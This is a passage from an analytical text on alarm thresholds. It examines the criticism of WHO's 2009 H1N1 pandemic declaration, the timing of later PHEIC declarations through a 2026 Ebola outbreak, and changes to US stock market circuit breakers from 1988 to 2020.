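WHO tried to explain that phase 6 did not describe severity. Two days before the declaration, Keiji Fukuda, its senior official for health security, told journalists that the new phase would mean the virus had spread more widely, not that patients were sicker. Chan said on 11 June that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity. But WHO had not defined "moderate", and it used such words to describe both a single patient's illness and the pandemic as a whole.

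### The case against WHO

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, held an inquiry led by the British MP Paul Flynn. The inquiry concluded in June 2010 that governments had wasted large sums of public money and frightened people without good reason, and it criticised WHO's secrecy. That month, the medical journal BMJ published an investigation by Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter. They reported that WHO had not disclosed that experts who helped write its 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had also done paid work for Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which made the main antiviral drugs.

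WHO made such suspicions worse by keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret until 10 August 2010, the day it declared the pandemic over. It had wanted to protect the members from outside pressure. When it published the names, it also revealed that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. It had not considered any of these serious enough to exclude anyone.

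Critics also accused WHO of changing the definition of a pandemic to fit a mild virus. Since 2003, its website had described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, after a query from a CNN reporter, WHO deleted those words without noting the change. It later said that the phrase had been a description and never part of the formal definition. This is true, but the defence is weaker than it sounds because WHO had no formal definition of a pandemic. It had only rules for declaring one, which it had changed twice in ten years.

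| Guidance | Condition for declaring a pandemic | Did the 2009 virus meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A new subtype causes several outbreaks in one country and spreads to others, with serious illness and death likely in at least one segment of the population | Probably not, because H1N1 was not a new subtype, though it did cause serious illness in some groups |
| 2005 | A new subtype spreads widely and persistently in the general population | Not on a strict reading, for the same reason |
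| 2009 | A virus of animal origin causes sustained community outbreaks in two countries of one WHO region and one country of another | Yes |

The 2005 guidance defined a new subtype as one that had not circulated in people for at least several decades. Other H1N1 viruses had circulated since 1977, so a strict reader could have concluded that the 2009 virus did not qualify as new, however far it spread. The critics were therefore right that the change in the rules mattered. Removing the severity requirement may have mattered less than they thought, because the 1999 rule required serious illness in only one segment of the population, and the 2009 virus was unusually dangerous for pregnant women.

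The timing is strong evidence against the charge that WHO rewrote the rules for this virus. WHO began revising them in November 2007 and posted a draft online for public comment in October 2008, months before anyone in Mexico fell ill. The final version appeared, by unlucky coincidence, on the day the Emergency Committee first met. The deletion on the website did not affect the decision to declare a pandemic, but WHO was careless to make it without an announcement.

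The critics' most visible evidence was unused vaccine. France had ordered 94 million doses and cancelled 50 million of them in January 2010. But a surplus doesn't prove that the alarm was false. Governments had expected each person to need two doses, and tests showed that one was usually enough. A country that had ordered two doses for everyone would therefore have had half left over even in a severe pandemic. Public concern had also faded in some countries by the time vaccine was plentiful.

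### What the review found

Fineberg's committee interviewed WHO staff, members of both expert committees and drug company representatives, and read WHO's internal documents. It also heard from Flynn and the BMJ's editor. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions, and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence either. If WHO had wanted to trigger the vaccine contracts, it would have had little reason to delay declaring phase 6.

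This is good evidence against a deliberate scheme, but weaker evidence against more diffuse influence, in which companies fund the work of influenza specialists, who already regard influenza as a grave threat, and governments then rely on those specialists for advice. Such influence would leave little trace in meeting minutes. The committee thought critics had overlooked a simpler explanation, which was that public health officials believe in preventing disease and prefer to err on the side of safety when they are unsure.

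The World Health Organization review still criticized how WHO had run the alarm. It called the phase structure "needlessly complex" because there were more phases than distinct responses. The table of phases shows six phases for about three responses, and containment, the response for phase 4, was never feasible in 2009. The review also faulted WHO for lacking a consistent, measurable way to describe severity, consulting only three members of the Emergency Committee before announcing phase 5, and holding fewer press briefings after declaring phase 6. It found that WHO had invited suspicion of a "surreptitious shift in definition" with the website change and had then been reluctant to admit its part in the confusion.

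The committee did not assess whether the response was worth its cost, which it regarded as outside its task. Erring on the side of safety means choosing a low threshold, and justifying that threshold under the cost-loss rule requires an estimate of what a false alarm costs. The review listed the expertise that an emergency committee for an influenza pandemic should have, including virology, veterinary science and risk communication, but the list did not include health economics.

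### Whether it was a false alarm

The Phase 6 declaration was a correct alarm because the virus had spread between communities in several regions, which is what Phase 6 was designed to detect. By August 2010, more than 214 countries and territories had reported cases. Most people who called the declaration a false alarm meant that the virus had not caused the disaster they associated with the word "pandemic". Whether their criticism is fair depends on how many people died.

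WHO received reports of 18,449 laboratory-confirmed deaths. That count isn't comparable with the hundreds of thousands of deaths that experts usually attribute to influenza each year. Doctors never test most people who die of influenza, and the annual figures are statistical estimates that try to include the untested.

Dawood, Iuliano and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated global mortality associated with the first 12 months of 2009 pandemic*, made a similar estimate for the new virus. They combined infection rates from 12 countries with death rates from five rich ones, then adjusted for the higher risk of dying from respiratory infections in poorer countries. Their central estimate was 201,200 respiratory deaths and 83,300 cardiovascular deaths, together about 15 times the confirmed count. Their range for the total was 151,700 to 575,400 deaths. They had no direct figures on how often patients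 died in Africa or southeast Asia, where they estimated that about half of the deaths occurred.

*Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013) used death records from about 20 countries to estimate that the pandemic caused 123,000 to 203,000 respiratory deaths worldwide in the last nine months of 2009. WHO paid for this study, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention led the earlier one, so both had links to agencies that had raised the alarm. Still, the two teams reached similar totals by different methods, and neither total makes those agencies look good. Simonsen and colleagues estimated that an average influenza season before the pandemic caused 148,000 to 249,000 respiratory deaths, no fewer than the pandemic itself.

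The pandemic differed from an ordinary season mainly in who died. People under 65 accounted for 62% to 85% of pandemic deaths, compared with only 19% of seasonal deaths. Central estimates put the number of deaths under 65 at about 117,000, roughly three times as many as in an average season. According to CDC (2012), the pandemic took about three times as many years of life as the same number of deaths would in a typical season. By this measure it was clearly worse than ordinary influenza, though it was far milder than the 1968 pandemic, which killed about a million people, or the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 50 million.

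The pandemic's severity varied by country. Mexico and Argentina had about five respiratory deaths per 100,000 people, while France, Germany and Spain averaged 0.3. The loudest complaints came from Europe, where the pandemic was mildest and governments had bought large amounts of vaccine. A single global alarm could be justified in Mexico and still lead to an excessive response in France.

### What officials could have known in time

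Severity was hard to judge early on because nobody knew how many mild cases there were. On 24 April, Mexico had nearly 1,000 suspected cases and 59 deaths, which suggested that about 6% of patients died. By 18 May, it had 68 deaths among 3,103 confirmed cases, or 2.2%, while the United States had five deaths among 5,123, or 0.1%. The Mexican figures probably looked worse partly because doctors noticed the sickest patients first. On 11 May, WHO had said that the virus tended to cause "very mild illness" in otherwise healthy people outside Mexico.

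Other evidence was more alarming. In a study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died, many of them young. As late as August 2009, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The midpoint of that range was about five times the number of deaths later estimated. Officials who ordered vaccine that summer therefore had more reason for concern than the final death toll suggests.

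Under the cost-loss rule, the case for ordering vaccine also depended on when it would arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that vaccinating a population costs $10 per person and would avert losses of $1,000 per person in a severe pandemic. A government should then order vaccine if the chance of a severe pandemic exceeds 1%. If the vaccine arrives after four-fifths of the damage is done, it can avert only $200 per person, and the chance would have to exceed 5%.

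The first vaccine doses came about five months after manufacturers began work, which Simonsen and colleagues thought was too late to affect deaths in 2009. WHO eventually sent 78 million doses to 77 countries, but most arrived long after they would have done the most good, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, an interview with the review's chair by a research centre at the University of Minnesota. Waiting for reliable evidence on severity before ordering would have reduced waste in a mild pandemic but delayed the vaccine further in a severe one. Faster production would help in both cases. Contracts that let governments cancel part of an order would reduce the cost of a false alarm without delaying the first doses.

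### The 2013 guidance

The review recommended a simpler scale, perhaps with only three phases, and yearly practice at measuring the severity of ordinary influenza so that officials would be ready to do it in a pandemic. It recommended that governments consider severity when deciding what to do after the declaration, but did not recommend adding severity to the definition of a pandemic.

WHO largely followed this advice in *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management*, which it issued as interim guidance in June 2013. The new scale had four phases, called interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. WHO would still set the global phase according to the virus's worldwide spread, but governments were now to choose their measures by assessing the risk to their own populations rather than by following the global phase. The guidance also divided severity into how easily the virus spreads, how ill it makes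 people and how much strain it puts on health services and society.

This recalibration changed the response more than it changed the threshold. It would have suited 2009, when Mexico and France needed very different responses to the same virus. But it works only if countries can judge their own risk, and many could not. When WHO asked countries about their progress before the 2011 review, only 128 of 194 replied, and as few as 10% of those said they had fully established the surveillance and response capacities that the International Health Regulations require. A poor country without good laboratories may have little besides the global phase to guide its response.

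The guidance also did not specify how severe a virus would have to be to justify a given response. In the 2014 interview with CIDRAP, Fineberg said that how to measure severity and how to use it in defining a pandemic had not been fully worked out. The backlash had also given WHO's leaders a reason to hesitate before declaring a PHEIC, their other alarm, which the new phases did not replace.

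## International health emergency declarations since 2009

In April 2009, WHO declared a PHEIC over the new influenza virus four days after the first public report of cases. In 2014, it took more than four months to declare one over Ebola in West Africa. Some critics attributed the delay to the backlash over the influenza declaration, which many people considered a false alarm. If the critics are right, that declaration contributed to a missed alarm during an epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people. This would differ from the usual cry-wolf effect because the perceived false alarm changed the behaviour of the organization that issues the alarms rather than the people who hear them.

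### The criteria and the decision

Under the International Health Regulations, a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Regulations set no number of cases or deaths that makes an event extraordinary, so the threshold depends on the judgment of whoever applies the definition.

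Governments use a different test to decide whether to notify WHO of an outbreak. *Global Public Health Security* lists the test's four questions: whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. A government that answers yes to at least two must notify WHO within 24 hours. It must also report any single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza, a list that does not include Ebola.

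WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a PHEIC after assessing the event, consulting the affected country and seeking the views of an Emergency Committee, as *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes. The committee's advice is not binding. If the Director-General and the country cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General may still declare a PHEIC, according to *Study on major legal issues and solutions in pandemic treaty negotiations*.

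The Director-General can only declare an emergency or not declare one. A declaration can bring money, staff and political pressure, but it can also prompt other countries to close their borders. The Regulations provide no formal step for an outbreak that the Director-General thinks needs more international help but does not justify a worldwide alarm.

### Late and contested declarations

WHO announced the West African Ebola outbreak on 23 March 2014. The next day, when Guinea had 111 suspected cases and 79 deaths, officials recommended grade 2 on WHO's internal emergency scale, meaning "moderate public health consequences" (Honigsbaum 2017, *Between Securitisation and Neglect*). Reported cases fell in April and May, and several aid organisations moved their staff elsewhere. The virus then resurged, and by late July Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone together had more than 250 new cases a week.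 On 20 July, a visibly ill man flew from Liberia to Lagos, where he infected 19 people.

Director-General Margaret Chan declared a PHEIC on 8 August. By then nearly 1,000 people had died, according to CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, an Associated Press investigation based on internal WHO documents. Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015) put the toll above 11,000 by the following May.

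Another Ebola outbreak began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. The Emergency Committee advised against a declaration in October 2018 and April 2019, and again in June 2019, after infected people had crossed into Uganda. Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a PHEIC on 17 July 2019, after the virus had reached Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border, and more than 1,600 people had died.

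Ending that emergency was also difficult. By February 2020, the committee rated the risk as high in the country and region but low globally. It worried that withdrawing the PHEIC might harm the response "through diminishing focus", according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). Tedros ended the emergency on 26 June 2020. Officials had been reluctant to declare it because of the side effects, but later became reluctant to end it because it kept donors interested.

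The COVID-19 committee had 15 members, according to *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*, an account by one of them (Jee, 2020). They met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether to recommend a PHEIC. Some thought it was too early for an all-or-nothing alarm, and the committee suggested that WHO develop an intermediate level. On 30 January, the committee recommended a PHEIC and Tedros declared it.

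That week's delay probably did less harm than the weak response afterwards. Many governments took strong measures only in March, around the time WHO began calling COVID-19 a pandemic, a word that then had no legal effect under the Regulations.

In 2022, mpox spread through dozens of countries that had rarely seen it, mostly among men who have sex with men, and killed few people. The committee advised against a PHEIC in June. In July, nine members opposed a PHEIC and six supported it, but Tedros declared one on 23 July. It was the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's recommendation. WHO ended that emergency in May 2023. It declared a second mpox emergency on 14 August 2024, over a new variant spreading in central Africa. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) had declared its own continental emergency a day earlier, under a separate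 system that *From PHEIC to PHECs* presents as a way for African countries to rely less on WHO's.

| Event | Confirmed or publicly reported | PHEIC declared | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 21 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 4 days |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |
| Ebola, DR Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
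| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 days |
| Mpox, new variant | September 2023 | 14 August 2024 | About 11 months |
| Ebola, DR Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 days |

These intervals leave out the time before anyone identified the disease, which was about three months in West Africa. The first known patient there, an 18-month-old boy in Guinea, fell ill on 26 December 2013, according to *Learning from Ebola Virus*. A long interval doesn't prove that a declaration was late, since an outbreak may become an international threat only months after it starts.

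### Whether the 2009 backlash made WHO slower

The best support for the claim comes from the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts whom Chan appointed to review WHO's response. The panel listed the earlier criticism over H1N1 among the causes of the delay, but it also listed denial by national authorities, unreliable reporting, worries about trade and a WHO culture poorly suited to challenging governments. It did not rank the causes or give separate evidence for each.

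Other works make the claim more strongly. *Learning from Ebola Virus* links WHO's relaxed reaction to earlier accusations that Chan was an alarmist. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* says that the "overreaction" of 2009 hastened WHO's retreat from active disease control, which led to hesitation over Ebola. It also says the outbreak met the legal criteria in March 2014. Both explanations are plausible, especially since Chan and her senior adviser Keiji Fukuda had been the public faces of the influenza alarm. Neither work shows that the memory of 2009 affected a particular decision.

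The internal messages show officials worrying instead about the harm a declaration could do. On 4 June 2014, a WHO scientist told Sylvie Briand, head of the department for epidemic diseases, that senior staff in Africa had proposed a PHEIC. She replied that it would not help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved, and called using the Regulations a "last resort". On 10 June, Briand, Fukuda and others warned Chan that even convening an Emergency Committee "could be seen as a hostile act". Officials also worried about disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca.

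None of the messages that CBS News quotes mentions 2009. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the journalists quoted a selection, and few officials would admit in an email that they feared more bad publicity. The messages are much stronger evidence that diplomacy and economics influenced the decision. The memo of 10 June is hard to reconcile with a WHO spokesperson's later statement, reported in BuzzFeed News' *WHO: Politics Did Not Affect Decision To Delay Calling Ebola An Emergency*, that "political considerations did not play a role".

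The officials were right to fear travel bans. More than 40 countries, nearly a quarter of WHO's members, restricted travel or trade in ways WHO had not recommended, and the restrictions kept staff and supplies from reaching the affected countries. Barbara Stocking, the panel's chair, said in CMAJ's *Global health response to crises needs reform* (2015) that such bans "frighten people out of declaring". Briand told the Associated Press that a declaration was "sort of a death warrant" for a developing country.

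This explanation partly overlaps with the 2009 one. Countries had also restricted travel and trade against WHO's advice in 2009, and officials who remembered those restrictions could have hesitated in 2014 even if they were not worried about criticism.

Poor data also explain part of the delay. Guinea's health ministry shared only confirmed cases with WHO, leaving out suspected and probable ones. Pierre Formenty, a WHO Ebola specialist, thought it did so to reassure foreign mining workers, though a government spokesman denied that Guinea had hidden the scale of the outbreak. Families also hid sick relatives because they distrusted foreign medical teams. Armand Sprecher, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), later recalled that the few patients who reached its clinic in southern Guinea that spring were already close to death. If the outbreak had really been ending, he would have expected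 many admissions and few confirmed cases.

Specialists outside WHO also misread the situation. Honigsbaum reports that Pierre Rollin, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, returned from Guinea in May believing that the outbreak would soon die out. Earlier outbreaks had all been fairly small, with about 2,200 infections in total. Rollin had no institutional reason to fear a repeat of 2009, so his mistake suggests that a WHO without that history might also have waited in May.

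By June, bad data were a much weaker excuse. The 10 June memo said that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau, which rules out a belief that the outbreak was safely contained. It argued against a declaration because of the side effects. The lack of a declaration is therefore explained reasonably well by bad data from March to May and by fear of the consequences in the two months after that.

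Chan declared a PHEIC over polio in May 2014, which is evidence against a general reluctance to declare emergencies. But polio was a much easier decision, because WHO had a vaccine and had spent decades trying to eradicate the disease. The declaration helped an existing programme and carried little risk of looking foolish. A Director-General who had become cautious after 2009 might still have made it and hesitated over Ebola.

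Honigsbaum suggests that the backlash affected the Ebola response through WHO's procedures. After 2009, WHO created a graded emergency system, partly to make its decisions more transparent, and he argues that this system helped keep Ebola a low priority. However, the grades were separate from the legal process for declaring a PHEIC, and he accepts that senior officials could have overridden the procedures. He also emphasizes Ebola's absence from the list of automatically notifiable diseases. That seems less important, because the list governs what countries must report, and WHO already knew about Guinea's outbreak by March.

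The declaration for the Congolese outbreak of 2018 was the slowest of all, even though WHO had a new Director-General and had most recently been humiliated for acting too late. A simple theory of institutional memory would have predicted a fast one. In June 2019, the committee's acting chair said that there was nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, which is close to what Briand had written five years earlier. The downsides of declaring a PHEIC seem to have mattered more than which mistake WHO had made last.

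Studying only the late declarations is also misleading, because it omits the outbreaks where WHO held back and no pandemic followed. WHO considered declaring a PHEIC over Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in 2013 but decided that the virus did not meet the criteria, as *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* notes. MERS did not become a pandemic, so few people remember that decision. An organisation that hesitated equally over every outbreak would be right about most of them but get attention for the ones it got wrong.

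Criticism of WHO's 2009 declaration may well have made Chan more cautious, but the evidence can't show that she would have declared the Ebola emergency sooner without it. WHO had declared only one PHEIC before the backlash, far too few to establish how quickly it normally acted. WHO documents from the time record pressure from affected governments and fear of travel bans, both of which would have existed even if the 2009 virus had never emerged.

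An earlier declaration might also have achieved less than critics assume. After the declaration on 8 August, the United States promised up to 3,000 troops, and Britain, France, China and Cuba also promised help. But American missionaries with Ebola had flown home for treatment that same month, and in September a patient in Dallas tested positive. Kevin De Cock, who headed the Liberian mission of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought it was these cases that changed how the world saw the disease, and a PHEIC in June would have come before them.

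### Proposals for an intermediate alert

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel called the PHEIC "a single binary decision" and recommended that WHO consider a lower level of alert. An Emergency Committee could then meet earlier, and governments could send money and prepare before an outbreak became a full emergency. WHO referred the idea to a review committee under the French physician Didier Houssin. In March 2016, Houssin (2016) presented a version called the International Public Health Alert, with a standing committee to advise on it.

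*Toward a Common Secure Future* (Gostin, Tomori and colleagues, 2016) compared four commissions on Ebola. Only the WHO panel recommended an intermediate level. Another commission proposed a watch list of outbreaks, which WHO would send to governments daily and publish weekly. *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015) proposed giving the power to declare emergencies to a standing committee protected from political pressure. Such a committee might have helped in June 2014, when Chan's advisers were also responsible for keeping Guinea's cooperation.

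The cost-loss rule supports an intermediate level of alert. A weaker alarm should cost less, so it is worth sounding at a lower probability, as with the American duty officers' conference calls. But most of the cost of a PHEIC comes from travel and trade restrictions, which other governments impose whatever WHO advises. If they closed their borders in response to an intermediate alert, the alert would cost the affected country nearly as much as a PHEIC and bring less help.

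In 2014, WHO's internal scale already had intermediate grades. Officials liked grade 2 partly because it would not alarm Guinea's trading partners, and they kept the Ebola outbreak at that grade until late July. A public intermediate level would at least have warned other countries, but it could also have let cautious officials put off declaring a full emergency.

The panel also suggested insurance to compensate countries for the economic harm of reporting an outbreak, and possible sanctions for countries that imposed unjustified restrictions. Suppose a declaration costs the affected countries $500 million in lost trade and averts $5 billion of losses if the outbreak is going to become a large epidemic. Declaring is then worthwhile when the chance of a large epidemic exceeds 10%. If fewer restrictions cut the lost trade to $100 million, the threshold falls to 2%, which would make earlier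 alarms reasonable without a new alert level.

Sanctions had little political support, though. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) predicted that states would reject them, because those that restricted travel believed WHO and the affected countries had failed to meet their own obligations.

### The pandemic emergency

WHO's members adopted amendments to the Regulations in June 2024. These took effect on 19 September 2025, although the United States had rejected them. The amendments added a level above the PHEIC, the pandemic emergency. Negotiators had also considered a level below it, an "early action alert", but left it out.

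A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC over a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. The first three are that it has spread widely to and within several countries, has exceeded the capacity of their health systems, and has caused substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk of any of these is enough to meet that condition. The fourth is that it requires faster and more equitable international action involving the whole of government and society. The Director-General decides whether the conditions are met, again after advice from an Emergency Committee.

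Unlike the 2009 pandemic phases, this definition takes account of how much harm a disease does. It would probably exclude a virus that gave everyone a mild cold, unless so many people stayed home that the economy suffered. The words "high risk" allow the Director-General to act before damage occurs, though the Regulations don't state how high the risk must be.

The new level does not address the delay of 2014, which was a delay in declaring an ordinary PHEIC. It could help indirectly if governments came to treat a PHEIC as a regional warning and reacted more calmly, which would make declaring one less disruptive. But they might also ignore an ordinary PHEIC and wait for the higher level. Many governments ignored the PHEIC in February 2020, when no higher level existed.

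WHO ended the second mpox emergency on 5 September 2025, two weeks before the amendments took effect. The new distinction came into use in May 2026. On 15 May, Africa CDC reported 65 deaths and 246 suspected cases of Ebola in the Congolese province of Ituri. On 17 May, Tedros declared a PHEIC (WAM, *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda a global public health emergency*, 2026) but found that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency.

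WHO's Director-General declared the 2026 Ebola outbreak an international emergency before convening an Emergency Committee, according to dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency*. In 2014, WHO officials had feared that even convening a committee would offend the affected countries. The evidence in 2026 was still thin, with only eight laboratory-confirmed cases in DR Congo's Ituri province. But two travellers from the country had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital, and the cause was the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment, according to Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026).

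WHO again advised countries not to close their borders, saying travellers would use informal crossings where nobody could monitor them. It also warned that the outbreak was probably larger than reported, because a high share of the first samples had tested positive and at least four health workers had died. Tedros had acted within two days of the public report, but the virus had been spreading long enough to cause about 80 suspected deaths.

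## United States stock market circuit breakers since 1988

A stock market circuit breaker halts trading on every American stock exchange when an index of share prices has fallen by a set amount since the previous day's close. On 16 March 2020, this happened one second after the market opened. Nobody has to decide on the day whether a fall is serious enough, whereas WHO's Director-General can spend months deciding whether an outbreak is an international health emergency, because the definition contains no numbers. Exchanges and regulators instead use their judgment in choosing the threshold, which they have changed three times since 1988, twice to make halts rarer and once to make them more common.

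### Why stop a market at all

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or almost 23%. The next day, the trading system came close to failing. Sell orders overwhelmed buyers, trading stopped in many individual stocks, and several options and futures exchanges suspended business without coordinating. Rumours spread that clearinghouses, which ensure that buyers and sellers honour their trades, had failed.

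The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by Nicholas Brady, investigated the 1987 crash and recommended planned halts across all markets at once. It described the alternative as "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", as quoted in *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff report from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. On this view, a bad enough panic will stop trading whatever the rules say, and a planned halt at least stops every market together and tells people when trading will resume. The regulators who approved the first circuit breakers hoped a pause would give investors time to learn what was happening and bring back some buyers, but said they were not trying to keep prices from reaching new lows.

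A false alarm is a halt in a market that could have kept working, however far prices had fallen, and a missed alarm is a breakdown in trading without a halt. Both are hard to avoid because the trigger measures prices, while the danger is a shortage of buyers. Large price falls and shortages of buyers often occur together, but bad news can also make prices fall a long way in an orderly market.

### How fixed points drifted

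The exchanges set the first thresholds in Dow points. A fall of 250 points would halt trading for one hour, and a fall of 400 points would halt it for two. With the Dow at about 2,100, these thresholds equaled 12% and 19%. The federal working group that recommended them expected quarterly reviews to keep them near 12% and 20%, but the exchanges did not change them for eight years while share prices rose.

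| Rules | First trigger | Second trigger | Third trigger | Length of first halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points (12%) | 400 points (19%) | None | 1 hour |
| July 1996 | 250 points (4.5%) | 400 points (7%) | None | 30 minutes |
| Early 1997 | 350 points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) | None | 30 minutes |
| April 1998 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 1 hour, or less in the afternoon |
| Approved in 2012 | 7% | 13% | 20% | 15 minutes |

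By July 1996, the market needed to fall only about a third as far in percentage terms as in 1988 to trigger a halt, although nobody had decided to make the rule more sensitive. A sell-off on 8 March 1996 nearly caused the first halt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Rethinks Stock Market ‘Circuit Breakers’* (1996), and many traders and academics were calling the limits outmoded. That July, regulators halved the length of the halts and urged the exchanges to raise the thresholds. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* reported later that year that the 250-point trigger amounted to a fall of only 4.1%.

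The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 early in 1997 but still set them in points, the unit that had caused the problem. By October, the Dow had risen again, and 350 points had shrunk from 5.4% of the index to 4.54%.

A percentage threshold stays the same size relative to the index as the index rises, but a fall of 7% is still much more surprising in a calm year than during a financial crisis. None of the American rules has adjusted for how volatile the market already was.

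### The first halt, in October 1997

On 27 October 1997, after sharp falls in Asian markets, the Dow reached the 350-point trigger at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for 30 minutes. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second trigger at 3:30 p.m. The second halt was supposed to last an hour, so it ended the day's trading half an hour early. Prices fell again the next morning, but the Dow closed 4.7% higher.

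The first halt was a false alarm by the task force's standard. SEC staff later interviewed traders at 12 brokerage firms and three groups of mutual funds, and all the firms thought the first trigger was too low. Trading had been orderly, none of the firms had seen its customers panic-sell, and most had simply waited for the halt to end. The staff called the halt benign but of little use. They also found that the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945.

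The second halt may have been worse than that. After the market reopened, the stocks in the S&P 500, a broader index of large companies, fell by 0.10% a minute, compared with 0.01% in the morning and 0.03% in the early afternoon. Nearly every firm told the SEC's staff that the second trigger had pulled prices down towards it. This is the magnet effect, in which a price fall speeds up near a halt threshold because traders hurry to sell before the halt. It is the opposite of a self-defeating warning, because the alarm helps to cause the event that sets it off.

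The staff were more cautious than the traders and concluded that one event could not settle whether there was a magnet effect. Prices had not fallen steadily faster as the trigger approached, and the fastest falls came both early and late in the period. Some firms that traded by computer model said their models did not include the possibility of a halt, so it could not have made them sell faster. The market was also unusually volatile that afternoon, which could explain rapid falls without any magnet effect.

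Closing the market early had costs that a 30-minute pause did not. Investors who hold options and other derivatives often need to trade near the close to limit their risk, and one firm lost more than $1 million because it could not. Traders thought many firms could have had severe losses if the same halt had come on a day when large numbers of options expired.

The exchanges switched to percentage triggers in April 1998, halting trading after falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. They still converted these percentages into Dow points, but now recalculated them every quarter. The 10% trigger was initially about 900 points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*, and the SEC said that only a decline "of historic proportions" should now close the market. To protect the close, the new rules also switched off the 10% trigger after 2:30 p.m.

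### The flash crash, and shorter halts

That exemption applied on 6 May 2010. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., share prices plunged, taking the Dow's loss to about 9%, and then rebounded within minutes. Trading continued throughout, and a slightly larger fall would not have halted it, because the 10% trigger had already switched off for the day. This is usually overlooked, and the lack of a halt is put down to the fall stopping just short of 10%.

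The flash crash was a missed alarm by the task force's standard, because buyers vanished from parts of the market. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021), which contains the New York Stock Exchange's account of the rules' history, reports that about 14% of securities fell more than 10% below their 2:40 p.m. prices. Some traded at one cent. A market-wide halt may not have been the right remedy, since an hour's halt would have lasted several times as long as the crash. The futures exchange in Chicago paused trading in its main S&P 500 contract for only five seconds at about 2:45 p.m., just as the plunge ended, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the pause ended it.

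When the SEC (2011) announced proposals to change the old rules, it noted that they had stopped the market on only one day since 1988. In 2012 it approved new rules as a pilot. These lowered the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20%, measured falls in the S&P 500 instead of the Dow, and updated the trigger levels daily. Halts at the first two levels now lasted 15 minutes and could start as late as 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time closed the market for the day.

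The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; BATS Y-Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2012) gives two main reasons. The exchanges wanted thresholds that would respond to an event like the flash crash. They also argued that faster communications let traders assess a fall and return with new orders in 15 minutes, so a halt could serve its purpose with less disruption.

Under the cost-loss rule, a shorter halt can justify a lower threshold. Suppose an hour's halt costs 4 and averts a loss of 20 if trading is about to break down. The halt is worth calling only when the chance of a breakdown exceeds 20%. If a 15-minute halt costs 1 and averts the same loss, the chance has to exceed only 5%, so a smaller fall can trigger it. If 15 minutes is too short and averts half as much, the chance has to exceed 10%, which would still justify a lower threshold than for the hour's halt.

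This argument works for the first two triggers but not the third. The exchanges lowered the third trigger from 30% to 20%, and it still closed the market for the rest of the day. The change was smaller than it looks because the 1998 rules already closed the market if a fall reached 20% after 2 p.m.

Several people who commented on the proposal worried about the last 35 minutes of the day, when prices could now fall almost 20% without a halt. The exchanges replied that a 15-minute halt would disrupt the close. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, wanted the first trigger kept at 10% and did not want any fall to close the market for the day.

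At the same time, the regulator approved a separate system for individual stocks. It blocks trades outside a price band and pauses a stock for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. One advantage in an event like the flash crash is that it can stop trading at absurd prices in a few stocks without halting the thousands that are trading normally.

### Four halts in March 2020

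The new thresholds went unused until the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the 7% trigger fired four times in eight trading days.

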